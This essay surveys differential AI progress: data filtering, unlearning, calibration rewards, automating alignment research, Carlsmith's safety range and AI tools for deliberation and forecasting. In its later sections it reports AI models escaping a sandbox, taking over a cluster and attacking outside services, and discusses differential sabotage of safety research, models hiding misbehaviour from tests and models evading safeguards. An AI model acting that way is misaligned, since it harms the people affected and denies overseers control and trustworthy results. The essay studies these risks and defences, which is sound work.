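The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In the more selective version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than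 1 per cent as much computation as training.

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford later filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for those skills and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

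| Experiment | Parameters | Targeted knowledge after filtering | Cost to other skills | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About chance on the harder form of a biology test | None observed | Substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", number not given | 30.8%, down from 33.7%, on a test where guessing scores 25% | No significant drop | Not tested |
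| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology | Restoring the skill took up to 13 times as much text as after unlearning |

Filtering lowered the score of Anthropic's model by only 2.9 points, but that was a third of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents written for the test made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it as a second check on real data.

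The form of the test also affects scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original biology test, so they removed questions that models could guess without any knowledge. In the harder form, a model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

Filtering tokens works better than filtering documents because a mostly harmless page may contain one medical paragraph, which a document filter can remove only by throwing away the whole page. For the largest model, token filtering gave a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", against about 30-fold for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with one 7,000th of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size throughout the experiment.

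Nobody knows whether that trend continues in frontier models, which are much larger. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. Even in small models, filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors to their labels.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that is less affected by such labelling errors. It reserves some of a model's parameters for a hazardous subject during pretraining, so that the developer can delete them afterwards. Unlabelled text on that subject still mostly changes the reserved parameters, which suggests that the separation reinforces itself once it has begun.

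### Why later removal is less durable

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, would be more convenient because a developer could repair an existing model instead of training a new one. But unlearning usually suppresses knowledge more than it removes it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who compared the change to a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. A model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge to recover, so someone would have to teach it the subject.

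Withholding a skill from a model makes it harder, but not impossible, for others to add it later by retraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested retraining with only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training used, and they admit that this isn't a very large amount. They think good data may be a greater obstacle than computation, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. The added difficulty is most valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall or monitor them.

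Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the network's processing of harmful material, worked better in this case. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

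*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method for moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that has finished pretraining, so that it can be removed more thoroughly later. However, the other parts already hold some of that knowledge. When the researchers used only a rule like the one in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on a test of hazardous knowledge after they deleted the removable parts. With their full method, the deletion left less hazardous knowledge behind but also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

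### Facts, tendencies and programming

Filtering is less reliable against bad tendencies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe text as one step in building a safer model. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or try to help with a crime, without any specialised knowledge.

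If this is right, removing stories about deceptive machines might not prevent deception. Chen and colleagues still suggest filtering out research on how AI systems could deceive people, and Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to such uses. Filtering seems more promising for hiding facts, such as the details of a particular safety test, than for making a model honest.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject has been filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the model with medical tokens removed declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It apparently needed only to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

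Programming is harder to filter than medicine or virology because the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Repairing a flaw in software requires understanding how the software fails, which is also the first thing an attacker needs to know. A filter that removed everything useful to attackers would leave the model poor at programming.

Anthropic has therefore tried to shape these cyber skills in other ways. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to ITPro. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of the previous version. The Decoder reported large gains in other skills, including a rise from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent on a test of reasoning about documents. Holding one skill still while others improve would change the order in which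 models gain skills. But without results for the same model trained without these efforts, outsiders can't tell how much they achieved.

Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July, directly on offensive cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reported that on the company's own test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable system, at finding vulnerabilities but far behind at turning them into working attacks. Defenders would want roughly this combination of skills. However, Mythos 5 is more powerful overall, so the gap may have other causes. Anthropic also attributes Opus 5's cyber skills to general improvement, so a model can still gain these skills, though more slowly, without direct training on offensive tasks.

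Developers can restrict access to a model's skills without changing which skills it has. For example, Anthropic (2026) released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards that block high-risk tasks.

### Training protective skills early

Developers could also try to bring protective skills forward. For this they need practice tasks and a trustworthy way to score the answers.

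Developers can partly check how well a model finds flaws. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws. In 2024 the company trained a model called CriticGPT on programs with bugs that people had inserted, so the trainers knew what it should find. It also caught many naturally occurring bugs, but reported some that didn't exist.

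Nobody has a similar answer key for a new argument about whether an AI system is safe. Trainers could insert mistakes into sound arguments, but deliberate mistakes may be easier to find than those experts make unintentionally. If trainers instead reward objections that judges find convincing, the model may learn to persuade judges who can't tell whether its objections are right.

Forecasting has better feedback, because events eventually settle most questions. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and used a language model trained to forecast. Its average Brier score was 0.179, close to the 0.149 of a crowd of human forecasters (lower is better). In 2025 other researchers trained models to forecast using reinforcement learning, with rewards based on real outcomes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists forecasting among the subjects of benchmarks that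 Epoch AI recently began to track.

The feedback is weakest for the forecasts that matter most to safety. Training can't reward a forecast about 2036 until 2036, and forecasts of rare disasters yield little feedback even when they are short-term. Suppose a model puts the chance of each of 100 independent accidents at 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens, and training would then reward the model for its overconfidence.

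Calibrated reporting, in which confidence matches accuracy, has a simple mathematical solution when the answers are known. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it should always guess and has no reason to admit doubt. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward. If a model is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c*, its expected reward is

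p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²,

which is highest when c = p. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.36 on average if it says so, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. In their experiments, this made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate.

But a model trained this way has practised on questions whose answers the trainers knew. It might still be overconfident about a research plan that nobody can check, or misreport its own intentions. Testing how far calibration transfers to such cases would help distinguish between Epoch's two worlds. If skills are mostly separate, developers would need to train models to report honestly in each new area, including areas where they can't score the reports.

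Forecasting and bug-finding also have uses other than protection. Investors and armies want good forecasts, and a model that finds software bugs can help attackers as well as programmers. The best reason to prioritize these skills early is that people could use them to check other AI systems, including models that do safety research.

### What developers have reason to do and disclose

Developers have reason to train coding agents first because these agents bring in revenue and programs can score much of their work. A hospital or bank might pay extra for a model that flags uncertain answers. But many benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that gives that response when uncertain can score lower than one that guesses.

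Filtering uses little computation, but a developer could lose sales when the missing knowledge has legitimate uses, as virology does for a drug company. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and trusted customers an unfiltered one. Their experiments suggest that the developer could restore the missing material with fairly little computation, though an outsider would need a lot.

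Developers have disclosed little about such choices. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed, although Anthropic announced that it had left out cyber tasks. A developer could let outsiders judge its filter by training two smaller models, one with the filter and one without, and publishing both sets of scores. Chen and colleagues did almost this at Anthropic without having to release any of the hazardous text.

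## Can AI speed up safety research more than capability research?

Developers can choose what work to give a model even when they can't choose which skills it gains first. AI already does part of the research that leads to new AI. Whether safety research keeps up with capability research may therefore depend on how much of AI's work goes to safety and how useful it is there.

### Two feedback loops

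In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, from its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that can be developed safely. Risk evaluation means finding out how close the capability frontier is to the edge of that range, and capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where touching the slime on the walls releases poison gas. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime (safety progress), a torch to see it by (risk evaluation), and the patience to wait until the way is clear (capability restraint).

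AI could help with safety work by running alignment experiments, forecasting dangers or helping rival governments design an agreement. Better safety would let developers use a stronger AI, which could then do better safety work. But capability research has a similar loop that is easier to start. A stronger model can speed up capability research as soon as it works, whereas it helps safety only if developers can trust it and decide to use it for safety work.

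Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He suggests that this might be a good time to slow down, though he sees no decisive argument for it. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, a six-month pause during this period allows as much research as a pause of two and a half years before AI could help. He admits that slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down again later, because governments and companies would have had some practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead until AI is on the verge of being too dangerous and only then slow down.

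In the comments on the essay, a critic objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The critic also pointed out that a company may be able to build far less safely in practice than it could if it did everything right. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications deliberately. But the omission matters because a useful period for one careful company may end when a less careful one catches up. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, as he discloses in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he writes that he speaks only for himself.

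### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had already tried to organise its safety research around this idea. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to run many copies of this system to work out how to align superintelligence. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far.

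The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 per cent.

This episode shows that a company can easily break a promise to reserve resources for safety when nobody outside can check or enforce it. It isn't evidence that AI can't do alignment research, because the models of 2023 were too weak to test the idea. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he later helped run one of the experiments described below.

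### Why the speed-ups may differ

Research speeds up less than one might expect when AI helps with only part of it. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away at human speed and the method for controlling it is four years away. AI then makes 90 per cent of capability research ten times as fast, but only half of safety research. Overall, capability research speeds up 5.3 times and safety research 1.8 times, so the capability arrives first, after 1.1 years, and the control method arrives after 2.2 years. For both to arrive at about the same time, AI would need to make roughly 80 per cent of safety research ten times as fast.

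Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that as AI takes over more research and development (R&D), safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. An engineer who wants a model to train faster can time the training, but someone who wants a model to be honest has to allow for the possibility that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour, which would improve its test score without making it more honest.

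Some safety research is much easier to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people must evaluate mostly by thinking about the arguments. Testing whether a new training method reduces flattery is empirical. Deciding whether an argument for a model's safety will still hold once the model is far more capable than its makers is largely conceptual. Experts disagree about which existing conceptual work is good, and the field is young, so developers have few agreed examples to train an AI on.

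Some protective work does have clear scores. Chan and colleagues give the example of forecasting when and how people might use AI to build weapons. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons development, automation could help defenders more than attackers. Carlsmith adds that companies want AI to do many other jobs that are hard to check, so they have a commercial reason to get better at checking. But they might solve the problem only after capability research has sped up.

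Money and computing power also matter. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's researchers work on safety but they get only 3 per cent of its computing power. As AI replaces human researchers, computing power increasingly determines how much research each team can do, so safety's share of the research falls towards 3 per cent even if no one decides to cut it. However, testing a capability idea often requires a large training run, while many safety experiments use an existing model, so a shortage of chips might hold capability research back more.

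Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI's role in research and its effects. Several would help to show whether safety is falling behind.

| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's results on safety and capability research tasks | Which kind of research AI is getting better at faster | Most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Regular surveys of research staff | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | People may misjudge how much AI helps them |
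| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the work | Skilled participants are expensive |
| Deliberate sabotage by an AI under instructions | How much of it the company's checks catch | An AI that chose to sabotage work might act differently |
| Defects in AI-produced research, by level of human review | How many errors get past reviewers | Companies must label and track each piece of work |

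They recommend that companies begin with the research tasks and staff surveys, which are the easiest ways to compare the two kinds of research. A company could do both without revealing much about its methods.

### What AI has achieved on safety problems

In 2026, AI systems did well on safety problems where results can be scored. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains a language model to fix a given fault, such as flattering users, with very little human help.

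Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a research problem that the Superalignment team had studied, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Researchers usually score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

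(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could reach 80 with perfect supervision, a method that gets it to 70 recovers half the gap. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation, reports that the agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days). Anthropic announced the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and asked whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people building new models. The experiment can't answer that question because it only compared agents with humans on a single alignment problem.

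The broadest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude look for training methods and data that would correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Claude had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general capability. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude found fixes for all ten, and the best ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. Anthropic reports no loss of capability, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that the methods "largely" preserved it.

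An agent that tries many methods will find some that look good by luck. If it tests 100 useless methods on a benchmark where chance typically moves the score by two points, the best will appear to gain about five. The researchers therefore tested the winning methods on benchmarks Claude had not optimised for, and on Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The improvements also appeared in these tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

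A more serious limitation is that the researchers picked failures that public benchmarks already measure. The results therefore show how fast AI can work once somebody has built a good test, but not whether it can find a failure nobody has thought of or correct a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Anthropic was also assessing its own product.

### How much AI research does AI do?

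AI has had similar successes in capability research. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7 per cent on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI can improve an open-weight model by further training. Locus also beat the human baseline when given a huge amount of computing power. Correcting an alignment failure is much the same task with a different score to raise, so there is no obvious reason for safety research to be slower than capability research on problems like these.

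The evidence is less clear for open-ended research, where researchers must judge which experiments are worth trying. The Institute for Progress cites Anthropic findings from an eight-month period, which suggest that the company's models quickly became good at problems that had no clear specification and required them to think of several approaches and choose among them. Anthropic reported these results itself, and the tasks were ones its own staff work on. If judgement is still a bottleneck, it is a particular problem for the parts of safety research that lack a benchmark for correcting bad judgement.

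Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI generates half of new code at Google and that 47 per cent of software developers use AI tools every day. Neither figure is specific to AI research or shows whether safety teams benefit as much as capability teams.

It isn't clear that this automation has made AI improve faster. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarks show its Mythos models rising above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If AI is still doing little to speed up capability research, safety researchers have more time than the automation figures suggest.

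### Would the AI be safe enough to use?

Connor Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, call relying on AI for alignment research an "ordering error" because people would need to align the AI first. On this view, an AI clever enough to solve alignment is also clever enough to take control, so there is never a period when AI can safely do this research. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a similar worry and want smarter humans to do the work after a long pause.

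In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith replies that the AI need only be as good as the best human alignment researchers. Making such an AI safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe, so if people could manage the superintelligence on their own, they could also manage the AI researcher and then have its help. People can also supervise an AI about as capable as they are in ways that won't work on a far more capable one.

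This is a good argument against using human labour alone to align superintelligence. It isn't much of an argument against a long pause, because people might not be able to make either system safe. It also assumes that developers can keep a human-level AI under control while it does research, which requires giving it code, computing power and some freedom to experiment.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard this can be. The Institute for Progress recounts that several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This was a long way from overpowering humanity, so it doesn't rule out a useful period, but companies would have to control their models considerably better to take advantage of one. Running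 research agents in teams may make control harder. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Would anyone notice a wrong result?

Even an AI that isn't trying to take control could produce safety research that looks right but is wrong. It might cheat on a test or tell researchers what they want to hear. Researchers usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking its work.

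The amount of work AI can produce makes this harder. Suppose reviewers accept 90 per cent of sound results and 10 per cent of unsound ones. If human researchers produce 20 results and half are sound, reviewers accept nine sound results and one unsound one. If AI produces 1,000 results and a tenth are sound, they accept 90 of each. The field then has ten times as many sound results, but half of all accepted results are unsound. In capability research, a mistake usually comes to light when the new model fails to improve, but a mistaken safety method might appear to work until people depend on it.

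An AI that wanted power could deliberately do safety research badly while doing capability research well. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage. Developers might then see large gains from automation without realising that almost all of them were in capability research.

His main answer is to begin with empirical research and use it to improve the checks. For example, a team can secretly train a hidden goal into a model and see whether an automated researcher finds it. Because the team knows the answer, it can measure how often the AI is right about a question whose answer is normally unknown. When developers move on to conceptual work, they could then rely on the methods that did best in these tests. But planted goals, like planted mistakes, may be easier to find than natural ones.

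A post on Anthropic's alignment blog accepts that developers may never be able to argue confidently that a given attempt at alignment has worked. It proposes using perhaps half a dozen separate safeguards, called bumpers, to catch failures, and then trying again. The post concedes that reusing the same tests many times favours models that pass without being safe, and that some misaligned models would actively try to get past the bumpers. The method therefore works best on failures that the tests can still detect.

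In a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Faster safety research won't help much if companies don't use the results.

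### Moving resources when research becomes too risky

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress built on this request by proposing that the government and companies decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from that research to safety and society's defences, or to diffusion, meaning wider use of existing AI.

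The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft guidelines for this, covering the thresholds, the amount of human oversight and the balance between capability and safety research. It does not claim that automation already justifies moving resources. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who worked on the report, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

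This is a fairly pure form of differential technological development. A company has less reason to resist it than a simple pause, because it still earns money from chips that it moves from internal research to serving customers. If the thresholds were set well, the resources would also move at about the time AI could make good use of them for safety.

Moving computing power from capability research to safety research is more protective than moving it to customers. Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing power for automated capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If it moves 30 units from capability research to customers, it slows capability research but does no more safety research. If it sends 10 of those 30 units to safety instead, it triples its safety research and still has 20 more units for customers. Serving more customers can also bring in revenue that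 pays for more capability research later, and some of the new users may be attackers. The guidelines would therefore need to set a minimum share for safety research.

Safety teams might not be able to use a sudden increase in resources well. Computing power helps them most on problems with a reliable score, and a company told to spend more on safety might just improve its scores on existing tests or relabel capability work as safety work. Building tests for failures that nobody can yet measure takes people and time, so companies should start before they reach a threshold.

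The thresholds depend on information that companies mostly keep private. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. It therefore recommends that companies publish more about how they automate research, and that Congress require them to report incidents. Both measures would be useful even if no company crosses a threshold. The reallocation is harder to arrange. If only one company moves its researchers, it may fall behind its rivals, and governments would need a way to check that companies abroad were doing the same.

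## Can better judgement and philosophy be put ahead of technical power?

Safety research can't settle what a powerful AI should be for, or how much danger is worth accepting, even with plenty of staff and computing power. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that a principle about technology alone was therefore too narrow. They thought a good outcome also depended on solving certain problems in decision theory (the study of rational choice) and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting) before anyone built superhuman AI. An engineer might build a machine that reliably pursues a goal everyone comes to regret.

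Differential intellectual progress means "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is a special case of it. Applied to AI, differential intellectual progress includes philosophy in the safety work that should outpace capability research.

### From inventions to ideas and institutions

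Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, went further than Bostrom, who had compared one technology with another. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), treats technology as a whole as risky on average. He worries that society will acquire extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before it learns how to use them well, so he suggests advancing philosophy, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation.

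In a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird treats differential technological development as one part of differential intellectual progress, which also covers ideas in philosophy and the social sciences. He defines differential progress more broadly still, to include changes that need no new ideas, such as a country adopting democracy.

The boundaries are not firm. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom's later work defines technology broadly enough to include institutional designs and even ideologies, which makes his principle roughly equivalent to the widest of Aird's categories. There is still a practical difference, because a government can buy vaccines from a factory but has no comparably direct way to make its population more cosmopolitan.

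### Why philosophy may fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argues that AI may speed up technical work much more than philosophy. A computer can check a formal proof and a trial can test a drug, but philosophers have no agreed test for a right answer. An AI trained to please human judges might just learn to sound profound. Dai also worries that powerful AI could put people in situations where their moral intuitions no longer work, or talk them into bad ideas.

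*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Philosophy doesn't need a laboratory either, so AI could produce philosophical arguments just as quickly, but deciding which of them to believe would take longer.

Practical judgement has a similar problem, because people can't think ten times as fast. The same paper compares a century of technological change compressed into a decade to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

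One reply to Dai is that some philosophy has tests. Logic and probability theory both grew partly out of philosophical questions, and an AI could search a moral theory for contradictions without knowing whether the theory is true. Another reply is that people could postpone the hardest questions if they avoided irreversible choices. That would help a great deal, but it may not be possible to delay some choices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as examples legal rights for digital beings and ownership of resources in space, where early claims could be hard to undo.

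### Are growth and education safer bets?

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that economic development and human empowerment tend to do good in ways that nobody can predict. On this view, a donor can pay for schools or support economic growth without a theory of which ideas are dangerous. Some historical evidence supports Karnofsky's view. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in 2005 that rising living standards usually make a society more tolerant and more committed to democracy.

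Christiano disagrees, arguing that general progress mostly brings the same events forward. If he is right, donors achieve more by changing which kinds of progress come first. Tomasik's essay lists education and economic growth among areas where the effect is unclear, and Aird lists growth among both the developments that might lower risk and those that might raise it. Education could also do either, since schools train the engineers who build AI and the officials who have to regulate it.

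Growth and education reliably improve people's lives, but that doesn't mean they reliably reduce the risk from AI. They also work slowly. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in the late 2030s.

### Whose wisdom?

Calling something wisdom can hide a disagreement about values. A cosmopolitan might think a wiser world would have weaker national loyalties, while a patriot would see this as a loss. Aird tentatively gives pacifism as an example of a development that might lower risk. It could make war less likely if every country adopted it, but more likely if only the peaceful ones did.

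Tomasik looks for changes that benefit people with many different values, though he also asks when changes really do so. Factual accuracy is probably the best candidate, since two hostile governments can both want to know whether a missile warning is false. But accuracy isn't neutral, because a dictator who can predict protests is harder to remove. Better judgement lowers risk most clearly when the main danger is a mistake that nobody wants.

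### Tools for thinking and bargaining

AI might improve judgement much faster than schools can. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up AI tools that help people foresee dangers and agree on what to do about them. Companies will eventually build the profitable ones anyway, so Forethought thinks outsiders might speed up obvious products by only weeks or months, but neglected ones perhaps by years. When AI is improving quickly, even a few months could let a protective tool arrive before the danger it addresses.

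Outsiders could collect examples of bad decisions for training, write tests of negotiating skill, or design an interface that officials will use. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* favours projects that produce results soon and general resources such as datasets, because improvements tied to one model may not outlast it. Forethought thinks that roughly 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field should focus on such tools now. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much the tools would lower risk.

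Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes many possible tools, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) examines the tools for public debate in more detail. The table shows some of them. They are proposals, though early versions of several exist.

| Tool | What the user would get | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting on demand | An expert-level probability in answer to a typed question | Few past cases to learn from when events are rare |
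| Notes on misleading content | Context that readers across the political spectrum find helpful | Websites have to display it |
| Reliability tracking | A public figure's record on facts, predictions and promises | Lawsuits, and attacks from people with bad records |
| Fast facilitation | A summary of where a group agrees and a decision its members can live with | A group may agree on something false |
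| Automated negotiation | Deals that draw on each side's confidential information | Each side has a reason to bluff |

Cost is a problem for some tools but not others. Forethought estimates that an AI-written note on a social media post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting misleading rhetoric for a single reader is more expensive. If the system ran five 1,000-token checks on each sentence, someone reading 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, would need about 3 million tokens of AI output an hour. At late 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 an hour and possibly hundreds.

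Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people choose to say. A lie pays if

g > d × c,

where *g* is what the liar gains, *d* is the chance of exposure and *c* is the cost of exposure. If a politician gains 10 from a false claim and loses 50 when someone exposes it, lying pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. A tool that raised the chance from 10 to 30 per cent would make honesty the better policy. But *c* depends on voters, and if they forgive lies from their own side, better detection changes little.

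Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that a secure AI could act as a trusted intermediary in negotiations, so that each side could share secrets with it without revealing them to the other. A seller who would accept $60 and a buyer who would pay $100 could then make a deal even if neither would tell the other their figure. However, if the AI sets the price halfway between the two figures, the seller can raise it from $80 to $90 by claiming to need $80 rather than $60. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary bargaining system without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal when each side's valuation is private. An AI helps most if it can check the claims, for example by inspecting a company's records.

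Better coordination can also be harmful. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a clique keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or could lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them.

### What experiments have found

Forecasting has the clearest results. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. The gap is roughly that between being right 91 per cent of the time and 89 per cent of the time, with confidence to match. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. These scores come from well-defined questions,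 whereas an official worried about AI must first work out the right question to ask.

The best-known experiment in AI-assisted deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

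The study involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But the system didn't check facts, so it could help a group agree on something false.

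AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the AI's claims rated 99 per cent of them true and none false.

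### When AI argues better than experts

The same ability to persuade can serve any cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

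| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

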